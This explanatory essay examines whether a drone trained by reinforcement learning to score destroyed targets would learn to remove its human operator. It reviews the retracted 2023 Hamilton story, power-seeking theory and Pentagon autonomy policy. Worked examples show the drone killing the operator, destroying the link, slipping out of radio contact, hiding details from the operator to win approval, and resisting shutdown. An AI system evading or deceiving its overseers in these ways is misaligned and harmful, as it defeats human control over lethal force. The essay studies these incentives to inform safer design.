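# Would Rewarding a Weapon for Destroyed Targets Teach It to Remove Its Human Operator?

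## The story of the drone that killed its operator, and the question behind it

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, a rule awards or deducts points for the results, and the training procedure adjusts the software so that it tends to collect more points on later attempts. Programs have learned video games this way, and defence contractors have used the method to produce software that flies simulated fighter aircraft. In June 2023, a story about a drone trained this way spread worldwide. In the story, the drone earned points for destroying missile sites, and it killed its human operator, who sometimes forbade a strike. The US Air Force officer who told the story soon clarified that the Air Force had run no such test, but he maintained that one would plausibly end that way. Whether he was right depends on how reinforcement learning works, which we can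 examine without running the test.

### What Hamilton said in London

The officer was Colonel Tucker Hamilton, a test pilot who was then the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. He spoke at the Future Combat Air and Space Capabilities Summit, which the Royal Aeronautical Society held at its London headquarters on 23 and 24 May 2023. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023) is a long digest that covers his talk in a few paragraphs near the end, under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?", a reference to the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films. According to the digest, Hamilton had worked on Auto-GCAS, a system that takes over the controls of an F-16 to keep it from hitting the ground. He recalled that pilots had resisted it because it took control from them, whereas in the drone story a human overrides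 the machine. He warned the audience not to rely too much on AI because, he said, it is easy to deceive and arrives at strategies that nobody expected.

The drone in the story has to identify and destroy enemy surface-to-air missile sites, "with the final go/no go given by the human", and it gets points for the sites it destroys. Sometimes the operator vetoes a strike the drone has chosen, and the drone gets no points for that site. So, in Hamilton's telling, it killed the operator "because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective". The trainers then deducted points for attacking the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders. Both attacks are forms of operator removal, meaning acts by which the drone ends the human's power to veto its strikes.

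Hamilton gave almost no further detail. He did not give the point values or describe the simulator. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* raised three questions soon after the story came out. If the software needed human input before any lethal strike, how did it fire without that input? Had someone allowed it to rewrite its own parameters? And why did the trainers deduct points for attacks on friendly forces instead of making such attacks impossible, for instance with a geofence, a software boundary that the weapon cannot cross?

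The puzzle about human input arises because the story is ambiguous about whether the drone needed permission to fire. "Final go/no go" sounds like a weapon that may fire only after a yes, and Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force's 'rogue' AI* described a drone that waits for approval. Hamilton's words, that the operator "would tell it not to kill that threat", fit a weapon that fires unless someone says no. Killing the operator would leave the first kind of weapon unable to get approval, but would let the second fire without being stopped.

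### The correction, and what is known of the origin

The society posted its digest on 26 May. According to Sandboxx, it drew little attention until 31 May, when social media accounts began posting screenshots of it, often without saying that the events took place in a simulation. Vice, Insider and Fox News then ran the story, and Channel 4's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, ‘Kills’ Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* collected their headlines while checking the claim.

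On 2 June the society added a note to the digest, quoted by Sandboxx, in which Hamilton admits that he "mis-spoke". The simulation he had described was a "thought experiment" from outside the military, based on "plausible scenarios and likely outcomes". "We've never run that experiment," Hamilton told the society, adding that the Air Force would not need to run it to realise that "this is a plausible outcome". He also said the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, "real or simulated".

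Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek also issued a denial. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) quotes her as saying that the department "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations" and that the story was "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation". She suggested that reporters had taken Hamilton's remarks out of context and that he had meant them as an anecdote. Her account fits badly with the sentence that Robinson and Bridgewater wrote down, "We were training it in simulation". Hamilton's explanation, that he misspoke, is easier to believe. Three days later, Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, rated the claim False for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

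It is sensible to treat the simulation as something that never happened, because the story's only source withdrew it and neither Full Fact nor Channel 4 found any other evidence for it. Both conceded, however, that they could not check every simulation the military had run, and the denial from headquarters does not rule one out. The War Zone pointed out at the time that a Pentagon public affairs office might not have known about an obscure, purely virtual test at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where Hamilton commanded the 96th Operations Group.

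The origin of the thought experiment is unknown. Full Fact had no details of it and could not say where outside the military it arose. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that he had at first guessed it came from a seminar war game, in which people sit round a table asking "what if" (*What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled*, 2023). That would place the origin inside the military, contradicting Hamilton's correction, which placed it outside. When DefenseScoop asked to interview Hamilton, the Air Force sent a short statement.

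Hamilton has given interviews since, but no published summary of them clears the matter up. In *At Altitude*, Eddins introduces a conversation with him for the Air Force's own magazine and complains about media that show AI turning violently on its creators, but does not mention the drone. The summary of another interview, the Wings Museum's *Behind the Wings*, begins with the point that AI is "just software and math" that has to follow very narrow rules set by humans. That can be consistent with the London talk, which was about a drone that followed a narrow scoring rule to the letter. After he left the Air Force, Hamilton also appeared on a podcast episode, Davies's *Will AI replace fighter pilots*. Its running order includes an item of about eight minutes called "Thought Exercise Presentation". That item's title suggests that he returned to the story, but the show notes name no source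 for it.

### Was he right that it is plausible?

The correction did not withdraw Hamilton's second claim, and people who knew the field disagreed about it. Shanahan rejected it. "I don't think it could have happened the way it was described," he told DefenseScoop, and he pointed to the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09, which in his view would have caught the problem. Forever Wars' *The Three Laws of Robotics Will Be Violated Like All Other Laws* took Hamilton's side, arguing that the denial misses the point because the outcome remains plausible given the current direction of US military research and procurement. The two positions are closer than their tone suggests. Shanahan was mostly talking about whether such a weapon would pass review, and a review can catch a bad drone only if training can produce one.

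Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who has written several books on military AI, came closest to describing the mechanism. He told DefenseScoop that reinforcement learning often produces surprising behaviour. The cause is more often that the software has followed its directions literally or found a hack in the scoring, he said, and rarely that it has gained some "higher-level understanding" and turned on its controller. His example was a program that played Tetris badly but learned to pause the game just before the last brick fell, so that it never lost.

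Researchers call this specification gaming, which means scoring well by following the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Scharre's example makes Hamilton's story less dramatic, as he intended, but it doesn't make the outcome less likely. The Tetris program could learn to pause without understanding what losing means, as long as pausing was allowed and protected its score. A drone could learn to attack its operator in the same way if that action was available in training and protected its score.

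### Reinforcement learning, with the drone as the example

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023), an Air Force Research Laboratory paper, describes reinforcement learning as "learning to take actions". The software, called an agent, learns by trial and error which sequence of actions brings the most reward. The paper compares this to operant conditioning, the training of behaviour through reward and penalty. An example based on Hamilton's drone, with invented numbers, will explain the other terms.

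The state of the simulated battle at any moment includes where the drone and the missile sites are, how much fuel and how many weapons remain, and whether the operator has just said no. The drone observes part of this state through its sensors. It then takes an action, such as turning, climbing or releasing a weapon at a chosen point, and the simulator works out the next state. The reward function is the rule that gives points for what happened in each step, say ten for a destroyed missile site and nothing for anything else. An episode is one mission, from launch until the drone lands, crashes or runs out of time.

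Training tries to raise the return, which is the total of the rewards over an episode:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and so on. The factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight later points get. If γ is 1, they count in full. If γ is 0.99, ten points that arrive a hundred steps from now count for about 3.7. The value of γ matters to the story because an attack on the operator uses time and a weapon now but earns points only later, through strikes that nobody forbids.

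The drone learns a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. The policy is usually a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers that gives each available action a probability. Training changes those numbers to increase the average return. The operator does not appear in the formula for G. If the reward function neither rewards obedience nor penalizes disobedience, a veto affects training only by changing how many points the drone collects afterwards.

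An untrained policy acts more or less at random, and training deliberately keeps some of that randomness so that the agent keeps trying actions its current policy does not favour. This is called exploration, and it is how training finds new strategies. Suppose the simulator includes a ground station for the operator, and a missile can hit it. In one early episode out of thousands, a stray shot hits the station. No vetoes arrive for the rest of that mission, so the drone destroys two more sites than it otherwise would, and its return is twenty points higher. The algorithm makes the actions in that episode slightly more likely, including the shot at the ground station. One such episode has little effect, because returns vary for many other reasons. But if such shots recur and keep leading to extra points, the policy drifts towards routinely firing at the ground station. Hamilton said that the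 system "started realising" that the operator was keeping it from earning points, but the policy can change in this way without the drone realising anything.

Agents of this general type exist. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), a paper by a team from Lockheed Martin and the Air Force, describes a program that flew an F-16 in simulated dogfights for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The team separately trained a set of policies, each for a particular kind of situation, and a higher-level policy that selects which one controls the aircraft. They also used reward shaping, adding small intermediate rewards that steer learning towards what experts know to be good flying. The program beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course.

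Training happens in simulation because it takes an enormous number of episodes, and most of the early ones end in a crash. Afterwards, engineers usually stop adjusting the policy's numbers and install the fixed policy in the aircraft. From then on the drone collects no points and learns nothing new. It only applies the fixed policy to its sensor readings. A drone that attacked its operator in service would therefore be repeating behavior that had earned points in the simulator, rather than trying to earn points at that moment.

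### Five conditions

For a reward for destroyed targets to produce a weapon that removes its operator, five things have to be true together.

1. Removal raises the return. The strikes that the operator would have forbidden must be worth more points than the attack costs in time, weapons, risk and penalties. An operator who hardly ever says no gives the drone little to gain.

2. The learning algorithm responds to vetoes. When the operator stops a strike, what the drone does differs from what its policy chose, and algorithms differ in what they learn from such a step. Some take account of the points that an override costs, while others can learn as though nobody had overruled the drone.

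3. The simulator makes removal possible. The operator or the radio link must exist as an object in the simulated world, the drone's weapons must be able to destroy it, and its destruction must stop the vetoes. Somebody has to program each of these. If the "operator" is a line of code that answers no for one target in five, the drone has nothing to shoot at.

4. Training finds the strategy. A profitable sequence of actions that exploration never comes upon leaves no trace in the policy, and the longer and more exact the sequence, the less likely a random discovery becomes.

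5. The behaviour carries over to use. The fixed policy has to recognise a real operator's station or a real tower from real sensor data, and to act on it as it acted on the simulated one.

Hamilton's story takes place entirely in a simulator, so the first four conditions would be enough for it to happen as he told it. A real death would also require the fifth. The objections from 2023 apply to different steps in this chain. A geofence like the one The War Zone had in mind would make the attack impossible, in the simulator or in the air, regardless of the score. Shanahan's review process would take place after training and before use, so it would have to detect behavior the policy had already learned.

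Calling the claim "plausible" can mislead, because it requires five conditions to hold together. If each had, for illustration, an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones held, every step would be likely, but all five would hold only about a third of the time. Some of the conditions are also design choices rather than matters of chance. Before training starts, the people who write the reward function and the simulator decide what an attack on the operator would earn and whether the drone can carry one out at all.

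## When removing the veto raises the score

Once the numbers are fixed, arithmetic shows whether the drone would score more points by attacking its operator. Suppose the drone works under objection-only control, where it may strike unless a human says no. A mission offers N targets worth one point each. The operator vetoes each strike with probability v, and the drone scores nothing for a vetoed target. It can also start the mission by removing the operator, after which no vetoes arrive. The attack uses up a missile or time that could have gone into scoring, so the drone can then destroy only N − k targets.

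A drone that obeys scores N(1 − v) on average, and a drone that removes the operator scores N − k. Removal therefore earns more when

vN > k

Here vN is the average number of strikes the operator would forbid over a mission. Attacking the operator raises the score if those strikes would earn more points than the attack loses. With ten targets worth one point each, a veto rate of 30% and an attack that loses one point, the weapon scores an average of 7 points by obeying and 9 by removing the operator.

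A veto lowers the drone's score by the same amount whether the operator is protecting a nearby school or making a mistake. An attack on the operator breaks even at a success rate of about 26%, if a failed attack wastes one target and has no other consequence. However, 7 is only an average. In about 15% of missions the operator vetoes at most one strike, and obedience then does at least as well as removal, so a training procedure would need many episodes to detect the difference.

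### Rare vetoes, short missions and discounted points

Small changes to the numbers can reverse the result.

| Targets (N) | Veto rate (v) | Cost of removal (k) | Score for obeying | Score for removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| 10 | 5% | 1 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 40 | 5% | 1 | 38 | 39 |
| 3 | 30% | 1 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 10 | 30% | 4 | 7 | 6 |

If an operator forbids one strike in twenty, the drone has no reason to attack the operator during a ten-target mission, but it has one during a forty-target mission. In a three-target mission, it has no reason to attack even if the operator forbids 30% of strikes. Hamilton mentioned neither a veto rate nor a number of targets, so we can't tell whether the drone in his story would have had a reason to attack.

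The same rule applies partway through a mission, with N standing for the targets that remain. If the operator vetoes 30% of targets and removing the operator forfeits one target's worth of points, removal raises the score as long as at least four targets are left. Waiting only loses points, so the highest-scoring policy attacks the operator before the operator has said anything. In the story as most people picture it, the drone instead attacks after a series of refusals. Waiting would help the drone's score only if some operators were stricter than others and the drone had to find out how strict its own operator was.

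Discounting weakens the incentive to remove the operator. If targets are a hundred simulator steps apart and the discount factor γ is 0.99, each target counts for only 37% as much as the one before it. Attacking the operator means giving up the first target, the only one that counts in full. Over a ten-target mission, an obedient drone then earns 1.10 points, while one that removes the operator earns 0.58. Even if the mission went on forever, the operator would have to veto more than 63% of strikes before removal raised the score. With γ at 0.999, each target counts for 90% as much as the one before, and removal again scores higher, with 5.64 points against 4.65 for obedience. Engineers tend to choose γ for how well training runs, and probably few of them would expect such a small change in it to affect safety.

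### When a veto only changes the target

Contrary to the assumption so far, a veto often would not lose the drone a point, because the drone could fire the missile at another target. Suppose the drone carries four missiles, there are still ten targets, and the operator objects before launch, so the drone keeps the missile. The drone would have too few permitted targets for its missiles only if the operator vetoed at least seven of the ten, which at a veto rate of 30% happens in about 1% of missions. An obedient drone therefore scores about 3.99 on average, while a drone that fires a missile at the operator has three left and scores 3.

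In this version the drone has more targets than it can hit, and the vetoes only redirect its fire. The incentive to remove the veto appears as the drone gets more missiles. With seven missiles, obeying still scores higher, 6.44 to 6. With eight, removing the veto scores slightly higher, 7 to 6.82, and with ten the scores are again 9 to 7. An operator with the same veto rate therefore hardly lowers the drone's score when it has few missiles, but becomes an obstacle when it has many.

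But this protection depends on the targets being interchangeable. Suppose one of the ten targets is worth five points and the rest are worth one point each. The four-missile drone can replace a forbidden one-point target without losing points, but it loses four points if the five-point target is vetoed. It now scores about 6.8 points by obeying and 7 by removing the veto. Redirecting fire may also take fuel and time, so a drone that must fly far to its next target loses something with each veto even if it never runs out of permitted targets.

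Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, reaches a similar condition more abstractly. The paper considers a capable agent that treats its goal as settled and gives an override no credit for correcting its mistakes. A human's power to override such an agent always lowers how much of its goal it can expect to achieve. But Clark says the agent has an incentive to act only if some way of reducing the veto would gain it more than it would lose. Otherwise, Clark calls the loss "a regret". The four-missile drone with equal targets is a clear example, since vetoes lower its score by about a hundredth of a target per mission and no attack on the veto is worth making.

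Clark also points out that the agent has gentler alternatives to removing the operator, and that its choice depends on how much it gives up to use each one. In the ten-target mission with ten missiles, a drone that got the operator to veto 10% of strikes instead of 30% would score 9, the same as if it killed the operator. It might do this honestly, by confirming each target more carefully before announcing a strike. If the simulated operator relied on the drone's own reports, the drone might also leave out whatever makes the operator object. According to Clark, a goal that rules out harming people would still allow these omissions, since nobody has to get hurt.

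### The general argument for avoiding being stopped

Researchers were making a broader version of this argument long before 2023, mostly about machines without weapons. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro presented one at a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence. *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) records that an earlier speaker, Ron Arkin, had ended a talk on the ethics of military robots by suggesting that some of the audience might prefer to hear about chess machines. Omohundro told the audience that chess machines could be dangerous too.

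In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro gave a longer account that comes close to Hamilton's story. A robot's only measure of success is the number of chess games it wins against good players. It can't win games while unplugged, so it acquires a subgoal of not being unplugged. If it believes that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it also has a reason for "permanently stopping the roboticist", because its measure of success doesn't penalize murder. The score for Hamilton's drone initially has no penalty for killing the operator either. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reduced the argument to one he said his nine-year-old nephew could explain to his friends, which is that a machine that is off plays no chess.

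The Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI* retells an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot sent to fetch coffee disables its own off-switch so that nothing can interfere with the errand, since "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This general idea is called instrumental convergence. Some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gathering resources, help with almost any final aim, so agents with very different final aims can be expected to pursue them.

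A chess robot that is switched off loses everything it would have gained afterwards, but a drone whose strike is vetoed usually loses only that target and can go on scoring. The general argument about shutdown therefore doesn't automatically apply to vetoes, though it would fit better if a veto ended the mission. A drone that loses one strike in twenty keeps 95% of its points, so whether an attack would raise its score depends heavily on how many points the attack itself would lose.

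In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) questions another step in the argument, from the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals to the claim that the agent will pursue power. Money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. This is a good objection to sweeping predictions about intelligent machines. It applies less to Hamilton's story, where the drone gets points only for destroyed sites, so the scoring rule includes no fairness or welfare to weigh against the gain from removing the operator.

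Much of the philosophical dispute is also about far larger stakes. Thorstad argues against the claim that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) likewise finds that instrumental convergence needs substantial extra assumptions to support a catastrophic conclusion about machines that resist shutdown. The conclusion that a drone would attack one simulated ground station requires far fewer assumptions.

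### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, expressed the informal argument mathematically. They model an environment as a finite Markov decision process, with a list of states, a list of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. They leave the rewards unspecified and work out which actions would be best under many different choices of rewards.

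*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the counting with a Pac-Man example. Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him at once, or right, where he can end up with a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death gets the highest value in two of the assignments and a piece of fruit does in the other four, so most assignments favour staying alive because it leads to more outcomes.

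The theorems generalise this. Roughly, suppose the futures that one action leaves open include a relabelled copy of those left open by another, and the two sets are separate enough. Then the first action is optimal for at least as many arrangements of the rewards. Such models usually represent shutdown as a dead end, a state that leads only to itself. Turner and colleagues prove that policies which maximise long-run average reward tend to avoid dead ends, and conclude that agents following such policies "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible".

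These results assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that the environment has particular symmetries, which irregular randomness can break. The shutdown result is for average reward, the limiting case in which γ is 1. The theorems that cover every value of γ need symmetries that are harder to find. "Most" reward functions means most rearrangements of the same rewards, all counted equally, but designers do not choose among those rearrangements at random.

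The theorems also describe optimal policies, which score as high as possible, and training may produce a policy that scores much lower. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and give an example in an appendix. In one state, an agent has an astronomical number of actions to choose from, and each of two valuable outcomes can be reached by only one of them. An optimal policy would use those actions if the rewards favoured them, but an agent that learns by acting at random would almost certainly never find them. A drone could likewise keep earning 7 points because it never discovered a policy worth 9 during training.

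For Hamilton's drone, the theorems add less than their titles suggest. They are most useful when an agent's reward is unknown, but this drone earns a point for each destroyed site, so we can answer the question directly by comparing N(1 − v) with N − k. The drone's choice also does not fit the theorems neatly. A vetoed drone still has options, and attacking the operator uses up a missile, so each course rules out some outcomes that the other allows. An obedient drone with ten missiles could, with luck, destroy all ten sites, whereas one that fires at the operator can destroy nine at most.

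Turner and Tadepalli's later paper drops the requirements that the agent be optimal and see the whole state. It requires only that the process producing the decisions be retargetable, meaning that a change in its settings, such as swapping two rewards, can redirect it from one outcome to others. A process that led to death whatever the rewards were would not qualify. If every setting that leads to death has two variants of its own that lead to survival, then at least twice as many settings lead to survival as to death. Reinforcement learning is useful because changing the reward can redirect it, so the condition is a natural one for training procedures. But the result still only counts possible settings, and a designer uses only one of them.

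Thorstad argues that an agent acts on the values it has, and that we can learn little about what it will do from the existence of many rearranged values that would make it behave differently. As an example, he replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave once it has entered. If each state stands for something like counting sheep, Dreamland is hardly different from being off. But it has so many states that, by the counting argument, most agents should go there. Either there is an easy way to get agents to retire, or the number of states was never a good guide to their behaviour. I find the second conclusion hard to avoid for any particular agent, and it counts equally against using the theorems to show that a given drone would attack its operator.

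*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) raises a different limitation, which is that the theorems assume an agent that maximises a discounted sum of rewards or was trained to do so. This restricts the theorems as a theory of artificial agents in general, but the drone fits the assumption exactly.

### Reward as a training signal

The arguments so far treat the drone as pursuing points. Turner himself has objected to this assumption. He and Tadepalli explain in a footnote that a capable learning algorithm does not necessarily produce a policy that is best understood as optimising the reward function. Reward changes how the network behaves but does not ensure that the network will aim at reward, particularly in situations unlike those in training.

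A drone might be trained in a simulator that contains no ground station. Each time it destroys a site, training strengthens whatever computation led to the shot. The result may be little more than a habit of flying towards things that look like radar dishes and firing at them. That habit involves no estimate of future points, so a drone with only that habit would never compare vN with k. If its operator later vetoed half its strikes, it could not work out that attacking the operator would raise its score.

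This rules out one version of the story, in which a drone with ordinary training reasons in mid-flight that it should kill the operator because it wants a higher score. Another version is still possible, in which stray shots at a simulated ground station raise the return and training reinforces them until they become a habit. In that case, we can use the inequality to work out which way training pushes the policy, whether or not the policy itself represents that comparison.

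Training can keep the policies that score best without producing policies that aim at the score, although some people argue otherwise. Evolution favoured ancestors who left many descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception. A better argument is that the drone may not need to aim at points to have a reason to remove the operator. If the network has learned to aim at destroying missile sites instead, a veto gets in the way just as much.

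Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, make a formal argument along these lines. They assume that an agent learns some goal in training, which may differ from the reward function, and that this goal is drawn at random from all the goals for which its training behaviour would have been optimal. They illustrate this with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both consistent with that training, and when researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

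They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Suppose that by carrying on it can reach n states that it can revisit often enough for their rewards to add up. Then for every compatible goal that favours shutdown, at least n favour avoiding it, which is a share of at least n/(n + 1). With nine such states, that is at least 90%. A higher γ increases n, because later visits count for more.

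The proof fits the drone poorly. It requires a new situation from which the agent cannot reach any state it saw in training, whereas an air force would presumably train a drone on missions like the ones it will fly. It also depends on states that give reward repeatedly, and a drone can destroy a missile site only once before it moves on or runs out of fuel. Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions, including the random draw, and call for research on how likely they are to hold. Even without the proof, replacing "points" with "destroyed sites" does not remove the conflict with the operator.

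The other serious reply is that Turner's objection applies most clearly to policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions according to the returns that followed them. Other systems use a model of their surroundings to search for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward, so they do maximise reward, or their estimate of it. The boundary is not sharp, because a network trained by policy gradients might also learn to search. A drone that planned this way could attack its ground station without having attacked an operator in training, but only if its model predicted that destroying the station would stop the vetoes and the extra strikes were worth the missile.

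## What the weapon does when the operator is silent

The calculations so far are for objection-only control, where silence counts as permission. Under approval-required control, the drone may strike only after a human says yes, and a dead operator cannot give approval. Whether Hamilton's drone had anything to gain from killing its operator therefore depends on what its software did when it received no answer, which Hamilton did not explain.

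The rest of the passage that The War Zone reprinted is as ambiguous as "final go/no go". Hamilton said that the operator "would say yes, kill that threat", which suggests that the drone needed approval. But he also said that the operator used the communication tower "to stop it from killing the target", which fits a drone that attacks unless someone stops it.

The War Zone asked how the drone fired without human input, and the same question applies to its attack on the operator. If every launch needed approval, the operator would have had to approve the missile aimed at the ground station. Under objection-only control, an operator with enough warning could have vetoed it. If nothing enforced the veto, the drone could have ignored it and had no reason to attack the operator. The story therefore works only if the veto stops missiles fired at missile sites but not missiles fired at the operator.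 A simulator could work like that if it consulted the operator only about objects it had classed as enemy missile sites. That would be a strange way to build a weapon, but it is a believable shortcut in a hastily written simulation.

### One mission under four rules

In the earlier mission, the drone has ten missiles and ten targets worth one point each, and the operator refuses 30% of strikes. The drone gives up one target if it kills the operator or cuts the radio link. The scores depend on how the software treats the operator's refusals and silence.

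| Rule in the software | Operator in control | Operator killed, link intact | Link cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A veto blocks one strike; silence permits strikes | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| A veto ends the mission; silence permits strikes | 2.27 | 9 | 9 |
| Every strike needs approval | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Every strike needs approval, but a lost link permits strikes | 7 | 0 | 9 |

If a veto ends the mission, the drone scores its first point with probability 0.7, its second with probability 0.7 × 0.7, and so on. These ten probabilities add up to an expected score of about 2.27, and attacking the operator almost quadruples it. Under this rule, removing the operator raises the score once the operator vetoes about 2% of strikes, compared with more than 10% when a veto blocks only one strike. An air force might well prefer to end the mission after a veto, reasoning that a drone that has picked one bad target should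 not pick another. In training, that rule would make the operator a much bigger obstacle to a high score.

Approval-required control reverses the incentive. The drone loses all seven points if the operator dies, so training would, if anything, favour keeping the operator alive and the link working. But the zero in the table depends on how engineers enforce the rule. A separate piece of code has to hold the missile until a yes arrives, and each yes has to apply to one target and then expire. If the software instead stored the operator's latest answer and reused it until a new one came, a drone could ask about an uncontroversial target, get a yes, and then destroy the link. The stored yes would cover every later strike, so cutting off the operator would again raise the drone's score.

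Under the last rule in the table, a drone needs approval while the link works but may choose for itself once the link fails. That explains why Hamilton's drone would destroy the tower, but not why it would kill the operator, since a working link with nobody at the other end would leave it waiting for an answer. Both attacks benefit the drone only if silence over a working link also counts as permission. So Hamilton's story makes sense only under objection-only control, whatever he meant by "go/no go".

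A drone can also lose its link to the operator without shooting at anything. It can fly low behind a ridge, or out of radio range, and then strike all ten targets. If the detour uses no extra time or fuel, this raises its score at any veto rate above zero. When the operator refuses one strike in twenty, a drone on a ten-target mission would not raise its score by using a missile on the ground station, but it would by flying out of contact. Someone watching the mission might mistake the silence for ordinary bad reception.

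The War Zone also asked whether the test had a remote kill switch, or some way to turn off the drone's weapons, engine or sensors. A switch that depends on the same radio link stops working when the link does. Engineers can avoid this by having the ground station send a regular signal and making the drone hold fire whenever the signal stops. The drone then needs no approval for each strike, but it earns no points by cutting the link. If the station sends the signal automatically, it will keep sending it after the operator dies, so a person has to renew the signal by hand, much as a train driver keeps pressure on a dead man's handle.

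### What a drone can gain when it needs a yes

Under approval-required control, the drone's one obvious way to score more is to get more approvals. If the operator approves 70% of requests, the drone averages 7 points, and each further percentage point of approval adds 0.1 to that average. Unlike attacking the operator, winning approvals need not lose the drone any points, so even a slight improvement in the approval rate raises its score.

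The drone could win approval in a way the air force wants, by waiting until a civilian truck has left the missile site before it asks. It could also send a picture that leaves the truck out of the frame. In both cases the operator approves a strike they would otherwise have refused, and a reward that counts destroyed sites gives both the same point. Training the drone to send honest pictures would require some other source of information, such as a reviewer who later checks what was at the site.

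A drone could also ask again. Suppose it can resubmit each refused target once, and the operator judges the second request independently of the first. The chance of two refusals is 9%, so the average rises from 7 points to 9.1, slightly more than the drone in the objection-only version earns by killing its operator. A third request would bring it to 9.7. This overstates the gain with real operators, who remember what they refused, but not with a simulated operator that draws a random number for each request.

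A living operator can also be silent because they are busy. If the drone announces all ten strikes at once and the operator has time to consider only four, the other six go ahead under objection-only control, and the drone averages 8.8 points without attacking its operator. Under approval-required control, the six unanswered requests lapse and it averages 2.8. The drone therefore gains from flooding its operator with decisions under objection-only control, but does better to space them out when approval is required.

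The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, has the clearest official rules on what an operator must be able to see. It requires displays that trained operators can readily understand, "transparent feedback on system status", and technology and data sources that the relevant staff can audit. These rules would help an operator who wanted to check a suspicious picture. They do not specifically address software that has learned which pictures win approval, but the directive also requires testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which would surely include a learned habit of misleading the operator.

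### What Pentagon policy requires

The US directive requires that a weapon's design allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not define "appropriate". Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, notes that this phrase is unchanged from the original 2012 directive, which he helped draft. The War Zone overstated the requirement when it wrote that US policy keeps a human in the loop for decisions to use lethal force. In War on the Rocks, a former official whose office rewrote the directive recalls that many people inside the Pentagon also misunderstood the policy and believed autonomous weapons were prohibited.

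The directive allows both kinds of control. A "semi-autonomous" weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, which is roughly approval-required control. An "operator-supervised autonomous" weapon can select and engage targets by itself, but an operator can stop it, which is roughly objection-only control. Some weapons can do either. Scharre mentions the Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot, which both have several modes with different degrees of autonomy, so whether the weapon fires when the operator is silent may depend on the mode the crew chooses.

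This distinction bears on Shanahan's argument that the Pentagon's review would have caught a drone like Hamilton's. The directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode and some supervised weapons used for defence. If Hamilton's drone needed a yes for every strike, it could have skipped the senior review, though not ordinary testing, but it would also have had little reason to attack its operator. A drone that hunted missile sites and fired unless its operator objected would normally need the review. Because the first approval comes before formal development, officials could check the design for what the drone would do when its operator was silent, without having to detect harmful behaviour in a trained network. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can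 waive this review for urgent military need.

The directive requires "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", but this doesn't settle what a weapon does when nobody can use that ability. A separate rule partly covers that case. Weapons must complete their attacks within a time, an area and other limits that match the commander's intentions, and a weapon that cannot do so must break off or get further input from the operator. If the operator is dead or out of contact, it must break off. But losing the link does not by itself trigger this rule, so a drone still inside its permitted area and time could keep firing and comply with it.

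The Department of Defense's earlier *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) explicitly required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be built so that, if communications failed, they would not choose and attack targets an operator had not already selected. The 2023 version has no such sentence. The omission may matter less than it seems, because a weapon that starts choosing its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode, which normally brings it under the senior review.

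Even the old rule would not have removed the incentive completely. Suppose the operator selects all ten targets before launch and, on average, withdraws three during the flight as new information arrives. An obedient drone scores 7. If it cuts the link first, all ten selections stand, and it scores 9 while attacking only targets the operator had selected. To remove the remaining incentive, a lost link would also have to cancel the earlier selections, or the operator would have to give up the power to change them.

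Scharre points out another change that makes the link more important. The 2012 directive exempted supervised defensive weapons from senior review only if people were stationed alongside them, where they could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The 2023 version dropped that condition, so the operator of an exempt weapon can be at a distant console, unable to switch it off if the radio fails.

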